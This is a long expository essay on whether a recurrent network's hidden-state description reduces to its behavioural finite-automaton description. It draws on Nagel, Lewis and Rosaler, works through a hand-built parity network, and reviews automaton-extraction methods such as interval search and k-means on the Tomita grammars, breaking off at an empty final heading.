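# Reduction and multiple realisation in explaining trained recurrent networks

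## What are the two descriptions of a recurrent network that are being compared?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from step to step. The hidden state is the network's only record of what it has read. A training procedure usually sets the network's weights, adjusting them until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. The trained network may work very well even though nobody knows what the numbers in its hidden state represent.

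One can describe a trained recurrent network from outside, by recording which outputs follow which inputs, or from inside, by following its hidden state as it changes. If the pattern of outputs is simple enough, the outside description takes the form of a finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states as it reads its input. Philosophers of science use the word reduction for deriving one account's claims from another's, with the help of statements that connect their vocabularies, and it is natural to hope that the outside description can be reduced to the inside one. They also discuss multiple realisation, which complicates reduction. Systems that differ in relevant ways may all realise the same abstract machine, in the sense that each has states and transitions that play the machine's roles. Both descriptions must be exact before either idea can be applied to networks.

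### The network and its update rule

Two functions fix everything a recurrent network does:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the input symbol at step t, hₜ is the hidden state after reading it, and yₜ is the output. The update rule is f, the readout is g, and the starting vector is h₀. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, write the network in this form and leave f and g unspecified because they depend on the architecture. The network applies the same f at every step, so a network of fixed size can read a sequence of any length.

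*Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of university course notes on neural network theory, gives a concrete f by defining the "simple" recurrent network as hₜ = σ(Vhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ + b). V and W are weight matrices, and b is a vector of constants called biases. The activation function σ acts on each component separately. It might be a threshold, which gives 1 at or above a cut-off and 0 below it, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The readout is usually linear, a weighted sum of the components of hₜ.

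A mechanistic account describes how a recurrent network's hidden states are arranged and how the update rule moves the network from one to the next. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that a recurrent network is itself a kind of transition system, with a start state, a transition function and a set of accepting states, but its states lie in a continuous space with distances between them. A mechanistic account can therefore report that two hidden states are close together, or that repeated input of one symbol pulls the hidden state towards a fixed point. The states of an automaton can only be the same or different, with no distances between them.

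### Finite automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. It starts in q₀ and reads a string one symbol at a time, using δ to move between states. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state in F and rejects it otherwise. A language is a set of strings, and an automaton recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in it. The regular languages are those that some finite automaton recognises.

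An automaton that only accepts or rejects has two possible outputs. A Moore machine replaces F with a function λ that assigns an output to each state, so it can have more than two outputs and gives one after every symbol. Its δ corresponds to the network's f, and its λ to the network's g. The remaining difference is that Q is finite, whereas the hidden states may range over a continuum.

Some recurrent networks have no equivalent finite automaton. For example, no finite automaton can recognise the binary strings that contain more ones than zeros, because it would have to track the difference between the two counts, which has no limit. A simple recurrent network can recognise them, and *Recurrent Neural Networks* sets this as an exercise. Two ReLU units are enough, one to count ones and one to count zeros, with a readout that subtracts the second count from the first and accepts the string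 if the result is positive.

The situation changes if the activations can only be 0 or 1, as in a simple network with integer weights and an activation function that cuts values off at 0 and 1. The same notes prove that such a network always recognises a regular language. The proof constructs the automaton by taking every vector of zeros and ones as a state, adding a separate start state, and applying the update rule to each state with each symbol. With d units this gives 2ᵈ + 1 states, though many may be unreachable. In the notes' two-unit example, the table has five states, but every symbol leads from the start state to the vector (1, 0) and from (1, 0) back to itself, so the other three never occur. A usable inside description must specify which states the network can reach as well as which vectors it could in principle hold.

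In the opposite direction, the notes give a theorem, credited to Marvin Minsky (1967), that for any regular language there is a simple network with a linear readout that recognises it. Recurrent networks can therefore reproduce the behaviour of any finite automaton, but the theorem does not establish whether training finds such a network.

### States defined from outside

Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) treated an automaton as a "black box" that answers yes or no to any string. They were interested in what the box could do rather than in its circuitry. They described it as having internal states, but required only that there be finitely many, regardless of how many wires, tubes or relays a real machine might contain.

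A theorem of Anil Nerode's, which Rabin and Scott state in simplified form, shows how to talk about a machine's states without looking inside it. Two input histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the string uz belongs to the language exactly when vz does. For a machine with outputs, they are equivalent if the output after uz equals the output after vz for every z. Since z can be empty, equivalent histories must already agree at the present step. The theorem says that a language is regular exactly when this relation divides all possible histories into finitely many classes. The relation is now usually called the Myhill–Nerode relation, after Nerode and John Myhill, who proved a companion result in which symbols may be added on both sides of the history.

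A machine may have to distinguish two histories even when both require the same answer at the present step. Suppose the task is to say whether the number of ones so far is a multiple of three. The correct answer is no after one 1 and after two. If another 1 arrives, the first history has two ones and the answer is still no, but the second has three and the answer becomes yes. The continuation "1" separates the two histories, so a machine for this task must distinguish them.

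The equivalence classes can themselves serve as the states of an automaton. Reading the symbol s takes the class of u to the class of us. The choice of u within its class makes no difference, because if some continuation z separated us from vs, then sz would separate u from v, and u and v would not be equivalent. The output attached to a class is the output after any history in it. The result is the minimal automaton, the deterministic automaton with the fewest states that produces the behaviour, and it is the only one of that size apart from the names of its states. A behavioural account amounts to this automaton, in which two histories share a state if every continuation gives the same outputs.

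The same test works on hidden states. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, view a network as a state machine with possibly uncountably many states, and count two of its states as equivalent if no input word makes the network give different outputs from them. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell such states apart. When a network exactly mimics a finite machine, a whole region of hidden states may carry the information that a single state of the machine carries. (Their machines attach outputs to a state together with the current input, not to the state alone, but the idea carries over directly.)

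Van Rossem and Saxe observe that two histories that lead to exactly the same hidden state must be behaviourally equivalent, because the update rule and readout will produce the same hidden states and outputs for both when they are followed by the same symbols. But behaviourally equivalent histories may lead to quite different hidden states.

### A worked example: streaming parity

In the streaming parity task, the input is a sequence of zeros and ones, and after each symbol the correct output is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Two histories with the same parity still have the same parity after any continuation, because the continuation adds the same number of ones to both. Two histories with different parity already require different outputs, before any further input. Histories therefore fall into two classes, and the behavioural account is a machine with two states,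 Even and Odd. Even, the start state, outputs 0, and Odd outputs 1. The symbol 1 switches the machine between states, and the symbol 0 leaves its state unchanged.

Building a network for the task takes slightly more care, because a single threshold unit cannot compute the new parity. The new parity is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the old parity and the input, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. A unit with weights p and q and a cut-off c must stay off when both inputs are 0, so c is positive. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so p and q are each at least c. Then p + q is at least 2c, which is more than c, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, where it should be off.

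Grosse and Srivastava (2015), in *CSC321 Lecture 9 Recurrent neural nets*, slides for a course at the University of Toronto, get round this with two hidden units. One computes the disjunction ("or") of the input and the previous parity, the other their conjunction ("and"), and an output unit combines them into the new parity and passes it on to the next step. It is possible to drop the output unit and let the two hidden units read their own difference instead. Write o for the first unit and a for the second, and let both receive the same sum:

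sₜ = oₜ₋₁ − aₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Then oₜ is 1 if sₜ ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and aₜ is 1 if sₜ ≥ 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The network starts at (0, 0), and its output is oₜ − aₜ. This is a simple recurrent network in the sense defined above, where both rows of V are (1, −1), both input weights are 1, the biases are −0.5 and −1.5, and σ is a threshold at zero.

The difference o − a is the old parity, so the sum can only be 0, 1 or 2. At 0 neither unit switches on, at 1 only o does, and at 2 both do. The vector (0, 1) never occurs, because a sum that reaches 1.5 has already passed 0.5. That leaves three reachable hidden states and six transitions:

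| Hidden state (o, a) | Output o − a | Input | Sum | Next hidden state | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Given the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the network starts in state (0, 0) and moves to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and then (1, 0). It correctly outputs 1, 0, 0, 1.

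### Three states inside, two outside

The hidden state (1, 0) corresponds to Odd, and both (0, 0) and (1, 1) correspond to Even. The network is in (1, 1) when the count is even and the last symbol was a 1, and in (0, 0) when the count is even and the last symbol was a 0, or when it has read nothing yet. This difference has no bearing on the task, because the two states have the same output and the same successors, so the distinction disappears at the next step. Equivalent states are not always the closest together, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) are √2 apart but each is only 1 from (1, 0).

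So the inside description has three states, while the outside one has two. This raises the question of whether the table of hidden states explains the two-state machine's behaviour, and what would be needed, beyond matching outputs, for that to count as a reduction. It also raises the question of whether a different internal structure could produce the same behaviour.

Many different networks may realise the same machine. *CSC321 Lecture 15*, by Grosse, gives the truth table for the version with a separate output unit. In that version, only the parity bit passes from one step to the next, so the network carries forward two states rather than three. Training can produce far more states. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network of 100 ReLU units on parity sequences of up to ten symbols and listed its hidden states, counting nearly identical vectors as one. The resulting automaton had many more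 than two states, but it shrank to the two-state parity machine once they merged states that gave the same outputs for every possible input sequence.

Conversely, the same network may be described as more than one machine. The table above is a finite automaton with three states, and merging (0, 0) with (1, 1) gives one with two states. Both automata give the correct parity at every step on every input, so no record of the network's inputs and outputs is evidence for one over the other.

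## What must be true for the hidden-state description to reduce the behavioural one?

The parity network and the two-state machine agree on every output, but a reduction would have to derive the machine's transitions and outputs from the equations for the network's two units. Those equations don't contain the terms Even and Odd, so the derivation needs statements that connect these terms with activations. Much of the philosophical literature on reduction is about where such statements come from and how much a derivation that uses them establishes.

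### Nagel's two conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel treated every reduction as an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, the premises are the reducing theory and some auxiliary assumptions, and the conclusion is the reduced theory. Nagel set two conditions. The first, connectability, is that every term that only the upper theory uses must be linked to the lower theory's vocabulary. The second, derivability, is that the upper theory's laws must follow logically from the lower theory together with these links, which are known as bridge laws.

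Sometimes the vocabularies already match. Newton deduced Kepler's laws of planetary motion from his own mechanics, as Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, recall, and needed only the auxiliary assumption that a planet has very little mass compared with the sun. Heat is harder because mechanics has no term for temperature. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, works through the standard example, which treats a gas as n elastic particles with no preferred direction of motion. Mechanics then gives

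pV = (2n/3)⟨E⟩

where p is the pressure, V the volume and ⟨E⟩ the mean kinetic energy of a particle. The bridge law is T = (2/3k)⟨E⟩, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting it into the first equation gives pV = nkT, the gas law of thermodynamics.

For the parity network, the lower theory consists of the update rule, the readout and the starting vector (0, 0). The auxiliary assumptions are that every input is 0 or 1 and that the arithmetic is exact. The two bridge laws are that the network is in Even when o = a and in Odd when o − a = 1. Together, these premises entail the machine's start state, four transitions and two outputs.

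Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, explains that Nagel modelled reduction on a relation from logic, in which every theorem of the upper theory can be proved from the lower theory plus one definition for each upper-level term. Nagel thought this too weak by itself, so he also required the lower-level side of each definition to play a role in the lower theory. This rules out definitions that merely list unrelated cases. The definition of Even meets the requirement. It covers two hidden vectors, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but both satisfy o − a = 0, and the difference o − a is the only fact about the previous hidden state that enters the update rule.

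### Deriving a corrected theory

An upper theory that is even slightly false cannot be strictly derived from the lower one. Churchland and Churchland give the example of Newton's laws of motion and special relativity. At speeds far below that of light, relativity yields laws that we could not distinguish from Newton's by experiment. They are still not Newton's laws, because Newton treated mass as a property of the body itself, while in relativity a body's mass is relative to a frame of reference.

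Kenneth Schaffner amended Nagel's account in 1967 so that one need only derive a theory close to the upper theory. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend the amended account in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010), and Tešić sets out their version in three steps. First, one uses auxiliary assumptions to derive a special case of the lower theory. Second, one replaces its terms using the bridge laws, which gives a corrected upper theory. Third, one shows that the corrected theory is "strongly analogous" to the original. This phrase is vague, but Dizadji-Bahmani and his colleagues make it more precise by requiring the corrected theory to share the original's essential terms and to fit the evidence at least as well. They also accept partial reductions, in which only some of the upper theory's statements can be derived.

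This amendment suits trained networks, which seldom match an automaton exactly. Suppose a network computes parity correctly for forty symbols and then outputs 0 for ever. The two-state parity machine does not describe this network accurately. One could derive a corrected machine that also counts symbols up to forty, and it would match the network's outputs better, including the wrong ones. Whether the new machine corrects the parity machine or replaces it is a matter of judgement. Churchland and Churchland place historical cases on a spectrum from smooth reduction to outright elimination, as when oxygen displaced phlogiston, and networks could presumably fall anywhere along it.

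Dizadji-Bahmani and his co-authors restrict the auxiliary assumptions too. These must not entail the upper theory on their own or introduce concepts foreign to the lower theory. For a network, this rules out assuming that the hidden state keeps track of parity, since that is what the reduction is supposed to derive. Acceptable assumptions concern weights, activations or inputs.

### States defined by their roles

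On the account of Dizadji-Bahmani and his co-authors, bridge laws are factual claims that scientists posit. David Lewis thought that bridge laws could be conclusions instead. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, was concerned with mental and neural states, but the argument carries over to automata:

1. Even is the occupant of role R, by the definition of Even.
2. The condition o = a is the occupant of role R, by the network's equations.
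3. Therefore Even is the condition o = a.

Role R consists of being the network's starting state, giving output 0, persisting when the input is 0 and changing to Odd when the input is 1. The roles of Even and Odd mention each other, so Lewis avoids circularity by defining all the names together. In his example, a detective explains a murder by telling a story about X, Y and Z, names new to his listeners. Replacing the names with variables turns the story into the claim that there are three people who did these things, which philosophers call a Ramsey sentence. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to be the only three people who fit, then they are X, Y and Z. In the same way, Even and Odd are the only pair of conditions that fits the machine's transition table, which otherwise mentions only inputs, outputs and the start.

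The argument depends on the word "the" in its first two lines. According to Lewis, anyone who introduces names in this way implies that exactly one set of things fits the story. If two trios fitted the detective's account, Lewis would be inclined to call the story false and to say that X, Y and Z name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. If the detective only gets one time wrong, the names still refer to the people who come nearest to fitting, provided that they come near enough and that nobody else comes equally near.

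Lewis distinguishes two premises that could support the identification. The weak reduction premise is that certain things realise the theory. It implies the identity only when combined with the theory's assumption that it is uniquely realised. The strong premise is that those things, and no others, realise the theory, which implies the identity by itself. Uniqueness is in doubt for networks, so the strong premise is the one to establish.

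The condition holds for the parity network if Even and Odd are each identified with a set of reachable vectors. No single vector can be Even. The vector (0, 0) fails because a 1 takes the network from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and (1, 1) fails because a 0 takes the network from there to (0, 0). Only one pair of sets fits, because the network starts at (0, 0), which must be in Even. A 1 then takes it to (1, 0), which must be in Odd, and another 1 takes it to (1, 1), which must be in Even.

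However, this way of counting treats two conditions as one if the same vectors satisfy both. A network could run two copies of the pair of units side by side and output the average of their two differences. The condition o = a would hold in both copies or in neither, so the same reachable hidden states would satisfy it whichever copy is checked, and there would still be one occupant. Someone who regards the copies as separate parts would count two, and by Lewis's rule Even would then name neither of them. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, admit that philosophers have no agreed criteria for when two states or concepts are the same. They can set the problem aside because their examples are familiar physical quantities, but this is harder to do for a large network with many redundant units.

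Butterfield and Gomes nevertheless think that Lewis's bridge laws improve on Nagel's because they are "mandatory, not optional". They attribute this to a threefold division of vocabulary. The upper theory uses its unproblematic terms (the inputs and outputs) to specify what its problematic terms (Even, Odd) refer to. The lower theory independently specifies the same things in terms that the upper theory lacks (the activations o and a). Anyone who accepts both specifications must also accept the identity. Earlier philosophers had recommended identifying mental states with brain states only because it gave a simpler picture of the world, so critics could reject the identification.

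Philosophers disagree about how far functional reduction departs from Nagel's account. Ausonio Marras argued that it has to appeal to bridge laws and is therefore no real alternative. *Does functional reduction need bridge laws?* (2009) rejects both the premise and the inference in reply. For networks, where a bridge law comes from matters more than whether we call it one, because an identity that follows from the weights leaves researchers much less room to label hidden states the way they hope.

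Lewis allows that an identity might hold only for one species, or even one person. For a network, the natural unit is one set of weights. The identity of Even with o = a is therefore a claim about this network only, and Even may be something else in another. This restriction will matter for the argument that multiple realisation rules out reduction.

### A map between two state spaces

Nagel and Lewis treated theories as sets of sentences. Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, instead works with models of a single system, each with a space of states and a rule for how the state changes. Networks and automata already have this form.

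Rosaler's account centres on a function B from lower states to upper states. The lower model of a ball might give the position of every particle, and B would return the centre of mass. To get from a lower state now to an upper state later, one can apply B and then follow the upper dynamics, or follow the lower dynamics and then apply B. Reduction requires both routes to give approximately the same upper state.

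"Approximately" has a definite meaning. Suppose experiments show that the upper model tracks the real system to within a margin ε for a time T. The two routes must then agree to within 2ε for that long, because two descriptions that each lie within ε of the truth can differ by at most twice as much. (Rosaler writes the margin as a delta, which here already stands for the automaton's transitions.)

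The agreement usually holds only on a restricted domain of lower states. For a charged particle in quantum mechanics, B returns the average position and momentum, and these approximately obey Newtonian equations as long as its wave packet is narrow. The packet spreads with time, and once it is too wide the Newtonian description fails. Rosaler therefore argues that settling a reduction requires knowing where the upper model succeeds and how precisely, as well as examining the two sets of equations.

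For a network and an automaton, time moves in steps and the condition becomes simpler. Let R be the set of hidden states that the network can reach. A bridge map B assigns each of them to a state of the automaton such that

B(h₀) = q₀

B(f(h, x)) = δ(B(h), x)

g(h) = λ(B(h))

for every h in R and every input symbol x. The first line matches the starting states, the second the transitions and the third the outputs. If all three hold, the network and the automaton agree on every string. They begin in matching states, each symbol takes matching states to matching states, and matching states have the same output.

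### Checking the parity network

Let B send (0, 0) and (1, 1) to Even, and (1, 0) to Odd. The starting vector (0, 0) goes to Even, as it should. The outputs o − a are 0, 0 and 1 for the three vectors in that order, which are the outputs of Even, Even and Odd. That leaves the six transitions:

| h | B(h) | x | f(h, x) | B(f(h, x)) | δ(B(h), x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Even | 0 | (0, 0) | Even | Even |
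| (0, 0) | Even | 1 | (1, 0) | Odd | Odd |
| (1, 0) | Odd | 0 | (1, 0) | Odd | Odd |
| (1, 0) | Odd | 1 | (1, 1) | Even | Even |
| (1, 1) | Even | 0 | (0, 0) | Even | Even |
| (1, 1) | Even | 1 | (1, 0) | Odd | Odd |

The last two columns agree in every row, so B is a bridge map and the derivation goes through.

Some automata with the right outputs fail this test. For example, a four-state machine that counts ones modulo 4 and outputs 1 in its second and fourth states gives the correct parity for every string. The empty string and the string 1, 1, 0 both leave the network at (0, 0), but they leave the machine in different states, because it has counted no ones in the first case and two in the second. No function can map (0, 0) to both states, so the network does not realise the four-state machine.

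If a network's outputs match a minimal automaton's on all strings, a bridge map B always exists. Strings that lead to the same hidden state are behaviourally equivalent, so they also lead to the same state of the minimal automaton. B can therefore map each hidden state to the automaton state that its strings reach, and this map satisfies the three equations. It is the only map that does, because the first two equations determine B one symbol at a time.

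This result means that the existence of a bridge map to the minimal automaton adds nothing to perfect agreement in outputs. But the map can be specified in different ways. "Even is any hidden state that an even number of ones leads to" is true of the parity network, but it only restates the behaviour. "Even is any hidden state in which o = a" is a claim about activations, and we can check it against the weights without running any strings. Butterfield and Gomes mean this second kind when they refer to an independent specification.

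### Tolerance, inputs and string length

Trained networks rarely satisfy the three equations exactly, but Rosaler's error margin does not transfer directly because an automaton's states have no distances between them. We can instead allow for error in the readout, for example by counting an output of 0.97 as 1, and in the transitions, by letting the second equation fail for some proportion of them.

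That second allowance is riskier than it looks. In the parity machine, one wrong transition makes every later answer wrong until another error happens to cancel it. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, the answer after n steps is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2

With an error rate of 1 per cent, this falls from about 91 per cent after ten symbols to about 57 per cent after a hundred, which is hardly better than guessing. A bridge map that holds for 99 per cent of transitions may therefore support a derivation about short strings but not long ones.

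The hand-built network avoids the problem because its thresholds remove small errors. The sum that both units receive is always at least 0.5 away from either cut-off. Disturbing the sum by less than that does not change the next hidden state, so errors do not accumulate.

The derivation also assumes a restricted domain of hidden states and inputs. The vector (0, 1) has the output −1, which belongs to neither Even nor Odd, so the derivation holds only because the network never reaches that vector. The network can also compute a new hidden state from the input 2, but the machine has no transition for 2, so claims about the machine apply only when the inputs are zeros and ones.

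Whether a network has an equivalent finite automaton can depend on string length. The ReLU network that compares the number of ones with the number of zeros has none if strings can be any length. If no string is longer than N symbols, however, the difference between the two counts can take only 2N + 1 values, and mapping each hidden state to the corresponding difference gives a valid bridge map. The reduction then depends on the length limit, so anyone who reports the automaton should report the limit too.

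It is easy to run a trained network on all 2,047 binary strings of at most ten symbols, including the empty one, but doing so establishes nothing about hidden states that the network first reaches on the eleventh symbol. Extending the check to longer strings requires an argument from the update rule that the hidden state stays within the regions already examined.

### Prediction, explanation and identity

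Wherever its premises hold, a successful derivation lets us use the bridge map to predict the network's output on a given string from the machine alone. A bare list of hidden states with their labels is enough for such predictions.

Whether a reduction must explain the upper theory is more contentious. Nagel thought it must, so he wanted the lower-level side of a bridge law to play a role in the lower theory. Butterfield, following Elliott Sober, rejects that requirement and holds that a derivation containing many disjunctions can still explain. Dizadji-Bahmani and his co-authors do not require a reduction to explain. In Tešić's account of their view, reduction has two main aims: to show that the two theories are consistent, and to let evidence for either one support the other. Reduction in a trained network clearly meets the second aim, since an unexpected output on a new string counts against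 both the mechanistic account and the behavioural one.

The parity network does seem to offer an explanation, more because of its update rule than because of its table. The rule uses only the difference o − a, so the two Even vectors must have the same effects, and the cut-offs compute the exclusive-or of the old parity and the input. A table of thousands of hidden vectors from a trained network could pass the same check without showing a reader why it passed. Sober's point may show that such a table explains something, but it would explain much less than the parity network does.

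Identity is the strongest of the three claims. Dizadji-Bahmani and his co-authors hold that a reduction can succeed when a bridge law records only a correlation. Concluding that Even *is* the condition o = a requires Lewis's strong premise, and therefore a decision about what counts as a second occupant. Many researchers would also want to know what happens when somebody sets the hidden state by hand, which they cannot learn from the states a network reaches on its own.

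### Do bridge statements belong to either theory?

Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, argues that bridge laws belong to a third component, a "bridge theory", rather than to the upper or lower theory. The bridge theory has three parts. Partition fixes which lower-level states count as the same at the upper level, magnitude measures how many lower-level states fall into each class, and closure selects among the members of a class or assigns them weights. In one of Sticker's examples, the chemical bond, four methods of analysis divide up the same quantum state in different ways, and quantum mechanics gives no reason to prefer any of them.

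The parity network supports this only in part. The statement that Even is o = a uses both vocabularies, so neither theory contains it. But we don't need to add it as a separate assumption, because the network's equations and the two-state machine together allow exactly one bridge map, and we can deduce it from them, as Butterfield and Gomes would expect.

Magnitude and Closure also matter little here. Even contains two vectors and Odd contains one, but the derivation doesn't use these numbers because the two Even vectors are equivalent. Weights would matter for a different question, such as how often the network is in each vector. If the inputs are fair coin flips, from the second symbol onwards the network is in (0, 0) a quarter of the time, in (1, 1) a quarter and in (1, 0) half. These frequencies depend on the input distribution, which is not part of the network or the machine.

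Sticker's proposal has some force on the question of partition. For reduction, Sticker requires distinct upper descriptions to pick out distinct regions of lower states, which is true of any function, and also requires the classes to be stable as the system changes, which is much more demanding. Suppose an observer records only whether the first unit is on. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) now look alike, but after a 0 the first unit stays on in one case and goes off in the other. The class splits, and the observer needs three states to predict the record. The network's equations and hidden states are the same as before. The number of states in the machine has changed because the observer chose a different output to predict, and the update rule does not determine that choice.

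## How is an automaton extracted by grouping hidden states?

In the hand-built parity network, the condition o = a picks out the hidden states that count as Even. A trained network comes with no such condition and may have thousands of hidden vectors. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for these conditions by dividing the hidden states into groups, treating each group as one state of an automaton, and reading the automaton's transitions from the network's movements between groups. Each grouping is a candidate bridge map. The methods differ in how they form the groups and in how much evidence they give that the map satisfies the bridge-map equations.

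### The common recipe

Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, reviewed the methods of the previous fifteen years and found the same ingredients in nearly all of them. (The one exception ignored the hidden states and learned from inputs and outputs alone, a route that query-based methods later developed.) Written out as steps, the recipe is as follows:

1. Run the network on many strings, and record the hidden state and the output after every symbol.
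2. Partition the hidden states into finitely many parts, and treat each part as a state. The part that contains h₀ is the start state.
3. For each part and each symbol, note which part the network moves to next.
4. If hidden states in the same part move to different parts on the same symbol, choose one destination or change the partition.
5. Give each part an output, usually the one that most of its hidden states produce.
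6. Minimise the automaton by merging equivalent states.

A conflict in step 4 means that the proposed bridge map does not satisfy the transition equation, B(f(h, x)) = δ(B(h), x). Jacobsson points out that a deterministic network can look random to someone who sees only which part of the partition each hidden state falls in, because the partition ignores differences within each part that affect where the network goes next.

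Minimising is harmless, since it never changes an output. The doubtful step is the partition, because it assumes that one part is one state.

### Fixed intervals and breadth-first search

C. Lee Giles and colleagues developed the earliest of these methods in papers of 1991 and 1992, and Jacobsson found that it was still the most widely used in 2006. It divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, so a network with N units has q^N boxes. A breadth-first search then starts from h₀, applies every input symbol, and records which box each resulting hidden vector falls in. It repeats this from a vector only if that vector is the first to fall in its box, and it stops when no new boxes turn up. On the parity network with q = 2, the search visits three of the four boxes, and minimisation reduces these to the two-state machine.

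The search always produces a deterministic automaton with a transition for every state and symbol, because only the first vector to reach a box represents that box. The method assumes that all the vectors in a box have equivalent successors, and does not check whether a later vector would have moved somewhere else.

The choice of q offers a partial check on the extracted automaton. Giles and colleagues suggested starting with q = 2 and raising it until the automaton classified all the training strings correctly. This tests the automaton against the task, but a reduction requires it to match the network. If the network has learned a slightly different rule, the procedure could select an automaton that the network does not follow. In 1992, Omlin, Giles and Miller proposed a better check, extracting automata at several values of q and seeing whether they all reduced to the same minimal one.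 They took agreement as a sign that the network would generalise well. Agreement is also some evidence for the partition, since finer boxes would tend to separate vectors that behave differently.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units, though a network usually visits only a few of them. A more serious problem is that the search tries every symbol in every state it reaches, even where that symbol would never occur in use. Jacobsson describes a network that predicts the next letter in a stream of the chunks "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. The search returned many states that the network never visited when it read real streams.

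### Clustering

One can also choose the partition by clustering the recorded hidden states. In 1989 Cleeremans and colleagues trained networks on strings from a small automaton and applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest vectors first and then the closest groups. The clusters seemed to correspond to the automaton's states, but the researchers already knew the automaton and used it to name the clusters. Clustering also does not show how the network moves from one cluster to another. In Nagel's terms, it connects the two vocabularies without deriving any of the automaton's transitions. Some networks learned their task but had no clusters that matched the states. Jacobsson thinks this was probably because their clusters did not correspond one-to-one to the states of the minimal automaton.

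Later methods added the transitions, and many of them used k-means, which places K centres to minimise the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. This can group the vectors wrongly even when K matches the number of states in the right machine, which is two for the parity network. Fair coin flips put that network in (1, 0) twice as often as in either Even vector. With K = 2, grouping the two Even vectors together therefore gives an average squared distance of 1/4, while grouping (1, 0) with either one of them gives 1/6, so minimising the distance produces a wrong partition.

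Suppose the clustering groups (1, 0) with (1, 1). After a 0, the network stays in the group if it was in (1, 0) and leaves if it was in (1, 1). Since (1, 0) is twice as common, a majority vote keeps the transition inside the group and gives the group the output 1. The extracted machine then always outputs 1 after reading its first 1, so on long random strings it is right about half the time, no better than guessing. With K = 3, each vector gets its own part, and minimisation gives the correct two-state machine. Using more parts than the minimal automaton has states is therefore safer than using exactly as many.

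### The Tomita grammars

Most tests of extraction use the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over a two-symbol alphabet that Tomita proposed in 1982. Their minimal automata are known, so researchers can check an extracted automaton against the correct one. If a language needs a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave, the sizes below include it.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States in the minimal automaton |
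|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 5 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested k-means on all seven grammars in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). They used second-order networks, in which each input symbol effectively has its own weight matrix for updating the hidden state. For each grammar, they trained ten networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, each from a different random starting vector, until all ten correctly classified every test string of these lengths. They then clustered the hidden states with every K from 3 to 15, kept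 only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol, and minimised the resulting automaton. This gave 130 extractions per grammar.

Wang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified every test string correctly. All the extractions for grammar 1 succeeded, but only half of those for grammar 3, and the average over the seven grammars was 75 per cent. Most failures occurred at small values of K. One cause was that no training string had fewer than three symbols, and the extracted automata included extra states to enforce this minimum. The automata for grammar 3 had six states instead of five, so K = 3, 4 or 5 could not have worked. The 75 per cent average therefore depends heavily on the range of K that Wang and colleagues chose. For larger networks, a wider range of K gave the correct automaton.

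These success rates measure the automata's accuracy on the task, not their fidelity to the network. The two coincide only where the network makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained two small networks, with nine hidden units each, that classified all the short test strings for grammars 3 and 4 correctly. The automata extracted from them were right on 93 and 98 per cent of these strings, so those figures also measure their fidelity.

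On longer strings, an extracted automaton can be accurate but have almost no fidelity to the network. After 70 passes through the training data, a network for grammar 4 classified all the short test strings correctly but fewer than 1 per cent of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton extracted from it was right on all the long strings, so it must have disagreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of them. (The table's heading labels these numbers as errors, but in the text 1.0 is a perfect score.)

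Wang and colleagues see such cases as an opportunity, because the automaton could replace the network on long sequences. But they count as failures for a reduction, because at least one of the bridge-map equations must fail somewhere along those strings, even though the automaton describes the grammar correctly. The majority vote hides the problem by settling each conflict in favour of the most common outcome in the recorded runs. John Kolen had objected in 1994 that hidden states which start close together may drift apart, so a partition cannot be relied on. In reply, Wang and colleagues showed that their results hardly depended on the starting vector, provided that K was large enough, but this doesn't show that any particular part of the partition behaves as a single state.

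### Merging states that agree

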